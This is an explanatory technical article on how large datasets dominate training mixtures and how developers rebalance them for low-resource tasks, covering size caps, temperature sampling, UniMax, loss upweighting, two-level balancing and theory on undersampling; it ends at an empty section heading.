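# Large datasets that dominate mixed training data, and down-sampling and rebalancing for low-resource tasks

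## How one dataset comes to dominate a training mixture

Developers often train one machine-learning model on many datasets, which rarely match in size. A translation system may learn from sentence pairs in a hundred languages, and a language model from web pages, encyclopaedias and computer code. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites mC4, a collection of web text with 2,733 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 1 billion of Swahili. A model trained on text drawn at random from mC4 gets about 2,700 times as much English as Swahili, and tends to perform worse in Swahili as a result. In this pool, English is a high-resource language, meaning that it has much data compared with the rest, and Swahili is a low-resource one.

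Engineers respond by capping the influence of the largest datasets, sampling more often from the small ones, or discarding part of the large ones. Each method has drawbacks, and sometimes none is needed.

### The pooled objective

A dataset is a collection of examples, and a task is what the model has to do with them, such as translating a sentence or finding an organ in a scan. A loss function scores the model's output on each example, and lower scores are better. During training, the program repeatedly draws a small batch of examples, computes which change to the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) would reduce the batch's loss fastest, and takes a gradient step, which shifts the parameters slightly in that direction. The training budget is the number of steps or examples the developer has the resources to run.

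A training mixture draws its batches from several datasets. A dataset's mixture weight, or share, is the fraction of examples that come from it. The simplest way to set the shares is to concatenate the datasets and shuffle the examples. This is proportional sampling, in which a dataset with nᵢ of the N total examples gets the share wᵢ = nᵢ/N.

Training pushes down the average loss over all N examples. Dataset i contributes nᵢ examples with an average loss of Lᵢ, so for k datasets the overall average is

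J = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

The gradient of J splits in the same way, into each dataset's own gradient times its share. A dataset's weight in the formula depends only on its length, not on how important anyone considers it.

Take three datasets, A, B and C, under proportional sampling:

| Dataset | Examples | Share | Average draws in a batch of 1,000 | Loss change that offsets 0.01 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
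| A | 10,000,000 | 99.0% | 990 | 0.01 |
| B | 100,000 | 0.99% | 9.9 | 1 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.0099% | 0.099 | 100 |

C appears in roughly one batch out of ten. A fall of 0.01 in A's average loss offsets a rise of 1 in B's or 100 in C's, and most models' loss could not rise by 100. A language model that guesses at random among 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8. If a model went from perfect prediction on C to random guessing, an improvement of about 0.001 in A's loss would offset the change.

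Real mixtures are often less extreme than this but still lopsided. *MedVision* (2025) describes a medical-imaging mixture with 110,000 examples for detection and 5,500 for each of two other tasks. Sampling in proportion to dataset size would draw detection examples about 91% of the time.

Trained models also show a large dataset dominating, although this evidence is less clear than the arithmetic. *TSEmbed* (2026) compared an adapter (a small set of added, trainable parameters) trained on all tasks together with adapters trained on one task each. The joint adapter's similarity to the retrieval adapter, which had abundant data, peaked near 0.48 on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. Its similarity to the visual grounding adapter, which had little data, stayed near 0.10. But the two tasks also differ in kind, so data size may not explain the whole gap, and similar parameters do not guarantee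 similar accuracy.

In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), joint training worsened predictions of hardness, the property with scarce data, by 16.6%. An experiment that varied the amount of data indicated that imbalance caused most of this harm. But predictions of resistivity, which had the most data, also got worse, by 5.9%, so domination by the largest dataset cannot be the only cause.

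### When the shares matter

A dataset's tiny share of the mixture does not harm the optimum if one setting of the parameters minimises every Lᵢ. That setting also minimises J under any positive weights, whether a dataset's weight is 99% or 0.0099%.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, analyze a simple linear network in which k tasks share one layer of width q. If q is at least k, every task reaches its best loss whatever the task weights. If q is smaller, the layer is too narrow for all the tasks, and the task weights determine which ones do worse. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, saw something similar in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted the two classes' losses at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear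 effect on the networks' predictions.

This claim is about training loss. A model can fit C's thousand examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones, and large training runs seldom come close to a perfect fit.

One reason is capacity, the amount of information a model can store. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with 320,000 invented biographies and tested whether models could recall the facts in them. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% or less of the mixture, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

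One explanation for why web text can dominate a mixture of web text and biographies is that the model has limited capacity and, as in a knapsack problem, allocates it wherever it reduces the total loss most. Storing a biography reduces the loss in proportion to how often that biography appears in training. When biographies make up less than a critical share of the mixture, using the capacity for web text always reduces the loss more. This critical share is lower for larger models.

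From the pooled formula, one might expect a model to learn slowly from a dataset with a low share, but here it learned nothing from it. Invented biographies are unusually uniform, though, and Gu and colleagues expect a less sharp threshold for a real dataset that mixes easy and hard material. Shares in real mixtures can be very low. Wikipedia, for example, supplies less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, a recent family of language models.

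A model with enough capacity to learn all its training data can still learn mostly the common classes if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare by step 150, but it separated the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With losses weighted by inverse frequency, it was improving on all four digits together by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, rare classes take longer to tell apart than common ones by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance, and weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same solution. These results are for classes within one dataset, but a small dataset in a mixture likewise contributes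 little of the gradient.

How closely learning speed follows a dataset's share of the mixture also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves that, on a simple dataset, plain gradient descent is slow on rare classes, while a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient entry is insensitive to class frequency. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, consistently beat plain stochastic gradient descent on data with many rare classes. But Adam does not fully solve the problem, since Zhao and Thrampoulidis also used it and their model still learned the rare digits last.

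A larger model or longer training does not resolve a contradiction in the data. Suppose the same question makes up an equal fraction of A and of C, has a different correct answer in each, and contains no clue to which dataset it came from. Under the standard loss for such problems, the best possible model gives A's answer a probability of 99.99% and C's answer 0.01%.

A label can sometimes remove the conflict between tasks that share the same input. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained one model to translate between English and 102 other languages, and put a token naming the target language before every source sentence. Without the token, each English sentence would have had 102 different correct outputs, one for each language.

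### Transfer and interference

All this makes the large dataset look like a nuisance, which is only half the story. Training on one dataset can improve performance on another, which is called transfer, or harm it, which is called interference. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, measure this one gradient step at a time. They take a step on task i alone, check task j's loss before and after, and compute

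Zᵢ→ⱼ = 1 − (loss on j after the step) / (loss on j before the step)

If a step on i lowers j's loss from 2.0 to 1.9, the score is 0.05, which means i has helped j. A negative score means interference. The score from i to j can differ from the score from j to i.

When the score is positive, a large share for A partly helps C. A thousand examples are too few for a model to learn grammar, or what edges and textures look like. The model can learn these from a large related dataset, and then only has to learn what is specific to C from C's few examples.

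The translation system of Arivazhagan and colleagues shows both effects in one pool of 25 billion sentence pairs, with anything from 35,000 to 2 billion pairs per language. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. For translation out of English, the averages were:

| Training | 25 largest languages | 25 smallest languages |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each language | 29.34 | 11.72 |
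| One model, proportional sampling | 28.63 | 6.24 |
| One model, equal shares | 27.20 | 12.87 |

Compared with training on each language alone, pooled training with proportional sampling nearly halved the scores of the smallest languages. When every language had an equal share of the same pool, the smallest languages scored higher than they did alone. Their small share under proportional sampling therefore caused the drop, rather than the presence of large datasets. The largest languages scored lower in both pooled models than they did alone, and the drop was larger under equal shares.

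Transfer was also much stronger for translation into English than out of it. A model that only translated into English raised scores for the 25 smallest languages from 21.63 to 30.56, while a model that only translated out of English raised them from 11.72 to 12.98. According to the researchers, this is because every language pair in the first model trains the same English output, whereas each output language in the second is a separate task.

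*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured transfer over whole training runs of language models. It split training evenly between two languages and counted how many tokens the model needed to match one trained on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens. A model that needs twice as many, 84 billion, scores zero, because the second language's half contributed nothing. A model that needs 63 billion scores 0.5. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return. Average transfer was negative, at −0.23 for pairs with a common script and −0.39 for pairs without one.

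The same researchers fitted a formula for how loss changes as a model is trained on more languages. Loss rises because the languages share limited capacity, though less so in larger models, but each language also needs somewhat less data of its own. They estimate that quadrupling the number of languages without losing quality takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, or 32% fewer tokens per language. They gave every language an equal share of the data in these runs, so the estimate does not include the effect of imbalance.

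### Three goals under one name

People who want a model to "generalise to low-resource tasks" may want quite different things.

People training a model may care about a small dataset already in the mixture, such as Swahili in mC4. They can raise its share, but if they raise it too far, the model trains on the same few examples so often that it overfits.

They may instead care about a held-out task, which has no examples in the mixture. Such a task has no share to raise, so the model has to learn it by transfer from other tasks. Rebalancing can help only indirectly, for instance by making the training data more varied.

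Or they may care about a minority group within a single task. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test problems in which training and test data differ, describes a model that classified land use in satellite images correctly 55.3% of the time for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. The usual measure for this goal is worst-group accuracy, which is 32.8% here.

Koh and colleagues describe the training data as a weighted mixture of domains, such as regions, hospitals or cameras, and the test data as a mixture with different weights. They call it domain generalisation when the test domains have zero weight in training, and subpopulation shift when every test domain appears in training but in a different proportion. Their unseen domains differ less from the training data than most held-out tasks do, since a model tested on a new hospital still has to find the same tumours.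 The line between domain generalisation and subpopulation shift is not always sharp, because a region with only a handful of training images counts as a training domain but is nearly absent in practice.

### Two averages, two winners

Someone who compares two mixtures also has to decide how to average the results. Here are invented accuracies for two models on datasets A, B and C from above:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
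|---|---|---|
| A (99.0% of examples) | 90% | 89% |
| B (0.99%) | 60% | 75% |
| C (0.0099%) | 40% | 70% |
| Average over examples | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| Average over tasks | 63.3% | 78.0% |

The average over examples counts every example once, so A determines which model scores higher. Even if Model 2 scored 100% on both B and C, it would still trail, with an average of 89.1%. Model 2 leads by almost 15 points when the average is taken over tasks, because each dataset then counts once.

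Training involves the same choice. Proportional sampling minimises the average loss over examples, while sampling tasks equally minimises the average over tasks. A model that neglects C under proportional sampling is therefore following its objective, which may be the right one if users will send requests in the same proportions as the training data.

The average over tasks also has weaknesses. It gives a noisy score from a tiny test set the same weight as a precise score from a huge one. It also depends on how the tasks are divided. If A is split into ten tasks by topic, and each model scores the same on every one as it did on A, Model 1's average rises to 83.3% and Model 2's to 86.3%. The gap between them shrinks from almost 15 points to 3.

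## Rules for capping, down-sampling and rebalancing

Developers who do not want each dataset's share to be proportional to its size often use a fixed rule, a formula that computes mixture weights from dataset sizes before training starts. Some algorithms instead adjust the weights based on how well the model is learning.

A rule determines each dataset's share and how often its examples repeat. With a training budget of D draws, a dataset with nᵢ examples and share wᵢ supplies D × wᵢ draws, so its repetition count is D × wᵢ / nᵢ. A count of 5 means five full passes over the dataset, and a count of 0.1 means training uses about a tenth of it. The table applies the main rules to the same datasets A, B and C as before (10,000,000, 100,000 and 1,000 examples), with a budget of 1,000,000 draws.

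| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Passes over A | Passes over B | Passes over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.0099% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Size cap, K = 100,000 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.50% | 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Temperature, T = 1.43 | 96.0% | 3.8% | 0.15% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Temperature, T = 2 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.90% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| Temperature, T = 3.33 | 76.1% | 19.1% | 4.8% | 0.08 | 1.9 | 48 |
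| Temperature, T = 5 | 64.2% | 25.6% | 10.2% | 0.06 | 2.6 | 102 |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.03 | 3.3 | 333 |
| UniMax, N = 4 | 59.6% | 40.0% | 0.40% | 0.06 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The model trains on at most a tenth of A, whichever rule the developer picks. Depending on the rule, it trains on a typical example from C zero times, a few times or hundreds of times.

### Equal sampling

Equal sampling gives each of k datasets a 1/k share, regardless of size, and has no setting to tune. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small language model for European languages, compared three ways of dividing up the fine-tuning data (the examples for a later, shorter round of training). Its developers chose equal token counts for every language, repeating samples from languages with less data to reach them.

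That works when the smallest dataset is not too small. In the example, the model trains on C's thousand examples 333 times, so it can easily memorise them, while it trains on only 3% of A.

Equal sampling, like the average over tasks, depends on how the data is divided. Splitting A into ten collections would raise its share from 33% to 83%.

### Size caps and discarding

The developers of T5, a Google language model that treats every task as turning one text into another, wanted to mix unlabelled web text with much smaller labelled tasks. Under proportional sampling the web text would have filled nearly every batch, and the largest translation dataset would have crowded out most of the other labelled tasks. They therefore set a limit K on the size that the formula counts:

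rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σ min(eₙ, K)

Here eₘ is the number of examples in task m, rₘ is that task's share, and the sum runs over all tasks. A dataset with more than K examples gets the same share as one with exactly K. The program still draws from the whole dataset, but less often.

A cap limits the share of the largest datasets but leaves the smaller ones in proportion to their size. With K = 100,000, A's share falls from 99% to just under 50%, but B still has 100 times the share of C. All datasets at or below the cap get the same number of passes, which is the budget divided by the sum in the formula (1,000,000 / 201,000, or about 5). Lowering K to 10,000 would raise C's share to 4.8% and its number of passes to about 48. At K = 1,000 the rule becomes equal sampling, and at K = 10,000,000 it becomes proportional sampling.

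No single K suits every pool, and T5's developers found that the best value differed between tasks even within one pool. In *Exploring a Unified Sequence-To-Sequence Transformer for Medical Product Safety Monitoring*, Raval, Sedghamiz and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5 to find reports of drug side effects in text. They set K to 2¹⁴ (16,384) for both tasks and datasets and attributed that value to T5, but T5's developers had tested limits from 2¹⁶ to 2²¹.

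Their largest training set had 14,109 examples, so the cap on datasets had no effect. The cap on tasks affected only side-effect detection, which had 28,735 examples across its datasets. Based on the sizes they list, this cap raised the share of the smallest task, extracting drug dosages (167 examples), from 0.40% to 0.57%. Temperature sampling with T = 2, which they also tried, would raise that share to about 4%.

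One way to apply a cap is to discard the data above it. *Multilingual TASU* (2026), a speech recognition paper, used audiobook recordings in eight languages. The researchers kept at most 196,000 utterances from each of the five larger languages and nearly all of those from the three smaller ones. This left about 1.1 million utterances, a third of the collection. About 89% of them still came from the five larger languages.

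Cutting A to 100,000 examples would produce the same shares as a cap of 100,000, but a different training set. Under the cap, training uses about 498,000 different examples from A. If A is cut instead, training repeats the same 100,000 examples about five times and never uses the other 9.9 million.

Discarding data saves storage and processing. In *mHuBERT-147*, Zanon Boito, Iyer and colleagues (2024) trained a speech model on 90,000 hours of audio in 147 languages, after cutting down some large, popular datasets. They expected a variety of sources to matter more than quantity. Their method also has to compute and store features for all the audio before each round of training, which took 48 terabytes. They estimated that the 436,000 hours behind a comparable model would have needed about 270 terabytes. A size cap would not have reduced this storage or processing, because it leaves every recording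 in the pool.

### Temperature sampling

Temperature sampling shrinks the differences between datasets without setting a threshold. It raises each proportional share pᵢ to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

wᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Under this formula, if one dataset is R times the size of another, its share is R^(1/T) times as large. A has 100 times as many examples as B, so it gets 10 times B's share at T = 2 and about 2.5 times at T = 5. T = 1 gives proportional sampling, and a very high T gives nearly equal shares. A temperature below 1 gives the largest dataset more than its proportional share.

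The rule became common through multilingual language models, starting with mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Google wanted to give small languages more weight without repeating a tiny Wikipedia thousands of times. Many papers write the exponent as α instead of 1/T, so α = 0.3 and T = 3.33 are the same setting, and a lower α means more equal shares.

| Model | α | T |
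|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| XLM, vocabulary | 0.5 | 2 |
| XLM, training batches | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| XLM-R | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| mT5 | 0.3 | 3.33 |

XLM has two rows because Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, used the rule twice, with different exponents. They first used it to sample text for building the model's vocabulary, the list of words and word pieces that it reads and writes. If that sample had too little text from a language, the vocabulary would break the language's words into single characters. They then used the rule to sample training batches. Later comparisons sometimes give only T = 2 for XLM, but that value applies only to the vocabulary.

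Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, set XLM-R's value to 0.3, which they judged the best overall compromise between large and small languages. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, tried 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and also judged 0.3 the best compromise. They describe the choice as zero-sum because the model may overfit small languages sampled too often and underfit large ones sampled too rarely.

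The notation for temperature can mislead. Arivazhagan and colleagues print the exponent as T, but they also report that T = 100 gives nearly equal shares, which is true only if the exponent is 1/T. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), a paper on matching sentences across languages, reports a "temperature of 0.6" for part of its training. Taken literally, that would raise A's share from 99.0% to 99.95%, the opposite of what its developers wanted. They probably mean an exponent of α = 0.6, which is a temperature of about 1.67.

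Some developers change T as training proceeds. *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) uses a schedule that starts at 1 and ends at 5:

T(t) = 1 + 4 × (1 − cos πt) / 2

where t is the fraction of training completed. The model first learns mostly from the large datasets and sees more of the small ones towards the end. In the example, this schedule would take the model over C about 44 times, against 102 with T fixed at 5.

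The formula doesn't limit repetition, whether T is fixed or changing. It sets each dataset's share without regard to the training budget, so training for twice as long doubles every repetition count. The smallest datasets are repeated most. At T = 5, the model sees each example in C about 1,600 times as often as each example in A.

Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) report in *UNIMAX* that English has over 92,000 times as many characters in mC4 as Yoruba, the smallest language. With a sampling temperature of T = 3.33 and a budget of a trillion tokens, both typical of models at the time, training repeats the smallest languages more than 100 times. They warn that this repetition can cause overfitting, makes the model more likely to memorise private text, and uses up steps that could have gone to new examples.

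They also point out that there may be no temperature that balances the larger languages well and still protects the smallest from overfitting. In the example with three datasets, limiting C to four passes requires a T of about 1.69, which leaves B with a share of only 6%. The model then sees less than two thirds of B, although B could safely supply far more. Reducing A's share to four times B's requires a T of about 3.3, and the model then goes over C nearly 50 times.

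### UniMax

Chung and colleagues designed UniMax to separate these two decisions. It spreads the budget as evenly as possible, but never allows more than N passes over any language. They count the budget and the languages in characters, though the procedure works for examples or tokens too:

1. Choose a total budget and a limit N, and sort the languages from smallest to largest.
2. Set the remaining budget equal to the total.
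3. Take the next language in order, and divide the remaining budget by the number of languages that have no allocation yet, including this one.
4. If that even split would mean more than N passes over the language, allocate exactly N passes. Otherwise, allocate the even split.
5. Subtract the allocation from the remaining budget, and return to step 3 until no languages are left.
6. Divide each allocation by the sum of all allocations to get the shares.

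With N = 4 and a budget of 1,000,000 draws, UniMax begins with C. An even split among the three datasets would give C 333,333 draws, but four passes over it come to only 4,000, so it gets 4,000. That leaves 996,000 draws for A and B, or 498,000 each. Four passes over B come to 400,000, so B gets 400,000. The remaining 596,000 go to A, whose limit is 40 million.

The procedure starts with the smallest dataset so that its unused draws can go to the larger ones. If it started with A, it would allocate 333,333 draws to A, 333,333 to B and 4,000 to C, leaving a third of the budget unused. Step 6 would then scale up every allocation to fill the budget, and C would get six passes instead of four.

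*Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) used UniMax in a training run with a budget of about 850 billion characters and a limit of six passes over each language's text. The researchers based the limit on earlier work in which the value of repeated text fell quickly after about four passes. The model went over the Finnish text about 1.8 times, the Estonian 4.5 times and most of the other languages six times. UniMax would have given Swedish and Persian slightly more than one pass each, but the researchers fixed both at exactly one to make comparisons simpler and split the leftover budget between Estonian and Finnish. Longpre and colleagues used UniMax on a larger scale, to train models for a trillion tokens each on 420 languages.

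Temperature sampling keeps each dataset's share fixed, so repetition grows with the budget. UniMax limits repetition instead, which means the shares change as the budget grows. With ten times the budget, C would still get 4,000 draws and B 400,000, but their shares would fall to 0.04% and 4%, and A would have 96%. A long enough run therefore brings back much of the imbalance the rule was meant to remove. Beyond about 40 million draws, all three datasets reach the limit, and step 6 produces proportional shares. If the developer still uses the whole budget, the limit no longer holds and the model goes over every dataset more than four times.

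UniMax also gives every language with enough text an equal share of training, however hard the language is to learn or however much it gains from related languages. Its limit on passes can also be too strict. Chung and colleagues got better results with UniMax than with temperature sampling, but *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports the reverse for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's perplexity on low-resource text, where lower means better prediction, was 3.87 with UniMax and a limit of six passes, 3.22 with temperature sampling at T = 3.33, and 3.86 with proportional sampling. UniMax raised perplexity on high-resource languages without any gain on low-resource ones.

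### Upweighting

A developer can pursue any of these shares without changing which examples the program draws. Upweighting keeps proportional sampling but multiplies the loss on each example from dataset i by

vᵢ = wᵢ / pᵢ

where pᵢ is the proportional share and wᵢ is the share the developer wants. To imitate T = 5, the multipliers would be about 0.65 for A, 26 for B and 1,028 for C. On average over many batches, this gives the same gradient as drawing the examples in the new shares.

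Individual batches look very different. With a batch size of 1,000, C is still absent from about nine in ten batches, but when it appears, its one example carries more weight than the other 999 together. Li and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when each step uses the full data. They also prove that upweighting gives noisier gradients when each step uses a small batch, and that the difference grows with temperature.

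Upweighting adds no repetition, but proportional sampling draws only about 99 examples from C in the whole run, so the model would never train on the other 900.

### Balancing at two levels

Datasets often come in groups, such as the collections of recordings for each language in speech recognition. Balancing only the languages may leave one collection dominant within each. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with 25 European languages in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*. For most of these languages, more than 95% of the transcribed speech came from one collection of European Parliament recordings. Sampling Latvian or Maltese more often would mainly have given the model more parliamentary speeches.

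The usual solution is to apply the temperature formula twice. If group g has N_g hours in total and dataset d within it has n_d, then

share of d = (N_g^β / Σ N_h^β) × (n_d^α / Σ n_e^α)

The first sum runs over all groups, and the second over the datasets in group g. As before, an exponent of 1 leaves the proportions unchanged and an exponent of 0 makes them equal. Zanon Boito and colleagues used 0.7 for languages and 0.9 for the sources within each language, so they rebalanced languages more strongly than sources. Raval and colleagues applied the same idea to text, with tasks as the groups.

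Zanon Boito and colleagues criticise an earlier speech model for applying the formula once, with every pair of language and dataset treated as a separate language, because high-resource languages tend to have more datasets. Suppose one language has 1,000 hours in ten equal datasets, another has 10 hours in a single dataset, and the exponent is 0.5. The smaller language gets 9.1% of the draws if the languages are balanced first, but 3.1% if the formula is applied to each pair, because it then boosts each of the larger language's ten datasets as though it were a small language.

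The order in which collections and languages are balanced also matters. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), on speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, sets one exponent for whole collections and another for the languages inside each collection. *Omnilingual SONAR* does the same with its speech data, with both exponents at 0.5. Sekoyan and colleagues reversed this order and balanced the collections within each language before balancing the languages. If one collection has only English, another has English and Maltese, and both levels are sampled equally, then grouping by collection gives English 75% of the draws and Maltese 25%, while grouping by language gives each half. Grouping by language is safer for a developer who mainly wants to treat languages fairly, since a language's share then depends on its total hours rather than on how many collections include it.

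Equal sampling at two levels can cause a lot of repetition. In *Polyglot-Lion*, Dang and Ngo (2026) fine-tuned a speech model for Singapore's four official languages. Within each language, they copied the smaller datasets until they matched the largest. They then copied the smaller languages' data in the same way, so that each language supplied exactly 25% of the utterances. They chose this over temperature sampling because it needs no tuning and guarantees equality. But Malay had only two datasets, and one had just 2,667 utterances. By the sizes they list, one pass over the balanced data would repeat each of those recordings about 22 times, while including only a quarter of the largest Mandarin dataset.

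### What counts as size

All these formulas take dataset sizes as input, but developers measure size in different units. Lample and Conneau counted sentences, Xue and colleagues counted examples, the developers of Gamayun counted tokens, and Sekoyan and colleagues counted hours of audio. The choice of unit changes each dataset's share of the mixture when examples in one dataset are longer than in another.

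The training data of Dang and Ngo shows how much difference it can make:

| Language | Share of utterances | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 43.8% | 33.2% |
| English | 26.8% | 31.7% |
| Tamil | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| Malay | 4.3% | 7.5% |

Malay looks much scarcer when counted in utterances than in hours of audio, because its recordings are longer. What counts as an equal share also depends on the unit. Dang and Ngo gave every language the same number of utterances, which, based on their dataset sizes, would give Malay almost twice as much audio as Mandarin.

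Developers usually state training budgets in tokens, but the number of tokens in a text depends on the vocabulary. A vocabulary built mostly from English text splits words in other languages into more pieces, which makes those languages' datasets look larger than they are. The vocabulary also has to be built from a sample of the data, so the developer needs the dataset sizes before there are any tokens to count. Counting words avoids these problems but works badly for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words. Chung and colleagues therefore measured text in characters, and assumed four characters per token when they compared their budgets with those of earlier models.

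A developer can also mix units by accident. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a pool of text in eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, in which English would have 94.3% of the words under proportional sampling. The paper applied temperature sampling to the word counts, then used the resulting shares to set how many sentences to draw from each language. If English sentences in the pool are longer than average, English ends up with a larger share of the words than the formula specified.

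## What theory says about discarding, repeating and reweighting

Discarding data looks wasteful, because a size cap can lower a large dataset's share without removing any of it. A method that used data perfectly would never do worse with more, since it could ignore the extra examples. If discarding improves a model, the cause must therefore be some flaw in how real training methods use data. Theorists have studied this mainly in classification problems where one class or group (the majority) has many more training examples than another (the minority).

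Imbalance can hurt accuracy on the minority class even when data is unlimited. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) shows this with two classes whose measurements follow bell curves. Suppose the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart, and 99% of examples belong to the majority class. By their formula, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on this data misses 90% of the minority class, even when both curves are known exactly. If the classes were equally common, the best classifier would miss 16% of the minority class, but it would also get 16% of the majority wrong, up from 0.05%.

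Developers who discard majority examples, or repeat or upweight minority examples, all aim for a classifier suited to equally common classes. Xia and Klusowski also analyse a method that trains on the original data and then adjusts the predicted probabilities to correct for the imbalance. All these methods would give the same result with unlimited data and perfect training, but in practice they differ.

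### How the smaller group limits accuracy

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask whether any method can do much better than discarding majority data until the groups match. In their setting, a classifier receives a number x between 0 and 1 and predicts one of two labels. It trains on n_maj majority examples and n_min minority examples, and the test draws equally from both groups. They consider two kinds of imbalance:

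- **Label shift:** the groups are the two classes, and one class is more common in training than in the test. Within each class, the inputs follow the same distribution in both.
- **Group-covariate shift:** the groups contain different inputs, such as photographs from two regions, but the same rule links inputs to labels in both.

They assume only that the relevant curves are smooth. Under label shift, for example, the density of each class at two inputs cannot differ by more than the distance between those inputs.

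A classifier's excess risk is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. To find the minimax excess risk, take each method's worst result over all problems that fit the assumptions, then pick the method whose worst result is lowest. A method is minimax optimal, up to a constant factor, if its worst result shrinks at the same rate as that minimum. For label shift, Chatterji and colleagues prove that

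1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3)) ≤ minimax excess risk ≤ C / n_min^(1/3)

where C is a constant. The number of majority examples does not appear. Halving either bound takes eight times as many minority examples, and no number of extra majority examples lowers the bound on the left.

The bound on the right comes from a method that keeps only n_min majority examples and discards the rest. It then splits the range of x into a number of bins proportional to n_min^(1/3) and predicts the more common label in each bin.

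The proof of the bound on the left uses problems that are hard to tell apart. Each problem splits the range into K bins, and in each bin the density of each class is either flat or tilts slightly to the left or right. Choosing the likelier class at each point requires knowing which way the minority density tilts. The tilts are at most 1/(4K) high and the bins are 1/K wide, so a single minority example gives at most 1/(3K³) of information about any one tilt, on a standard measure. With K close to n_min^(1/3), all the minority examples together give at most about 1/3, which is too little to determine the tilt's direction. The resulting mistakes add an error proportional to 1/K, or 1/n_min^(1/3). Majority examples cannot help, because they come from the other class's density.

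The theorem shows that discarding data worsens worst-case performance by at most a constant factor, though that factor could still matter a great deal in practice. It does not prove that discarding beats keeping the data, because a method that kept every majority example and compared the fraction of each class in each bin would achieve the same rate.

The result changes when the groups overlap. For group-covariate shift, the lower bound is

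1 / (200 × (n_min × (2 − τ) + n_maj × τ)^(1/3))

where the overlap τ is 0 if the groups share no inputs and 1 if their inputs follow the same distribution. With 1,000 minority and 100,000 majority examples, the sum inside the cube root is 2,000 at τ = 0, 2,990 at τ = 0.01 and 51,500 at τ = 0.5. An overlap of one half therefore cuts the bound to about a third. Discarding may miss this gain, because it removes majority examples that resemble minority ones. Chatterji and colleagues consider so much overlap unlikely in real datasets.

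Majority data can also be more useful when more is known about the problem. If the labelling rule is known only to be smooth, examples with x below 0.5 reveal little about the labels above 0.5. But if the probability of a label is known to be linear in x, those examples help to estimate it everywhere. A language model that learns grammar from one dataset and uses it on another benefits from similar shared structure, which the theorem does not account for.

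The researchers also collected published results on how well discarding works. The first two rows of the table show overall test accuracy, and the other rows show worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Best alternative | Discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, made imbalanced | Sorting photographs into 10 classes | 87.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, made imbalanced | Sorting photographs into 100 classes | 59.5% | 53.1% |
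| CelebA | Recognising blond hair | 86.9% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | Telling waterbirds from landbirds | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 78.0% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | Detecting toxic comments | 72.0% | 71.8% |

On CelebA, discarding 97% of the training data gave results within the margin of error of the best alternative. On MultiNLI, discarding lowered the score by 9 points, so a minimax optimal method can still be a poor choice for a particular dataset.

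In their experiment, Chatterji and colleagues started with 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, used 80% of them for training, and tested on 1,000 of each. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in a 5:1 ratio gained less than 2 points over adding the dogs alone. They trained these networks with upweighted losses and early stopping. Two other methods gave similar results, including group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The results fit the theory, but they cover only one pair of classes.

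### Why large models may ignore the weights

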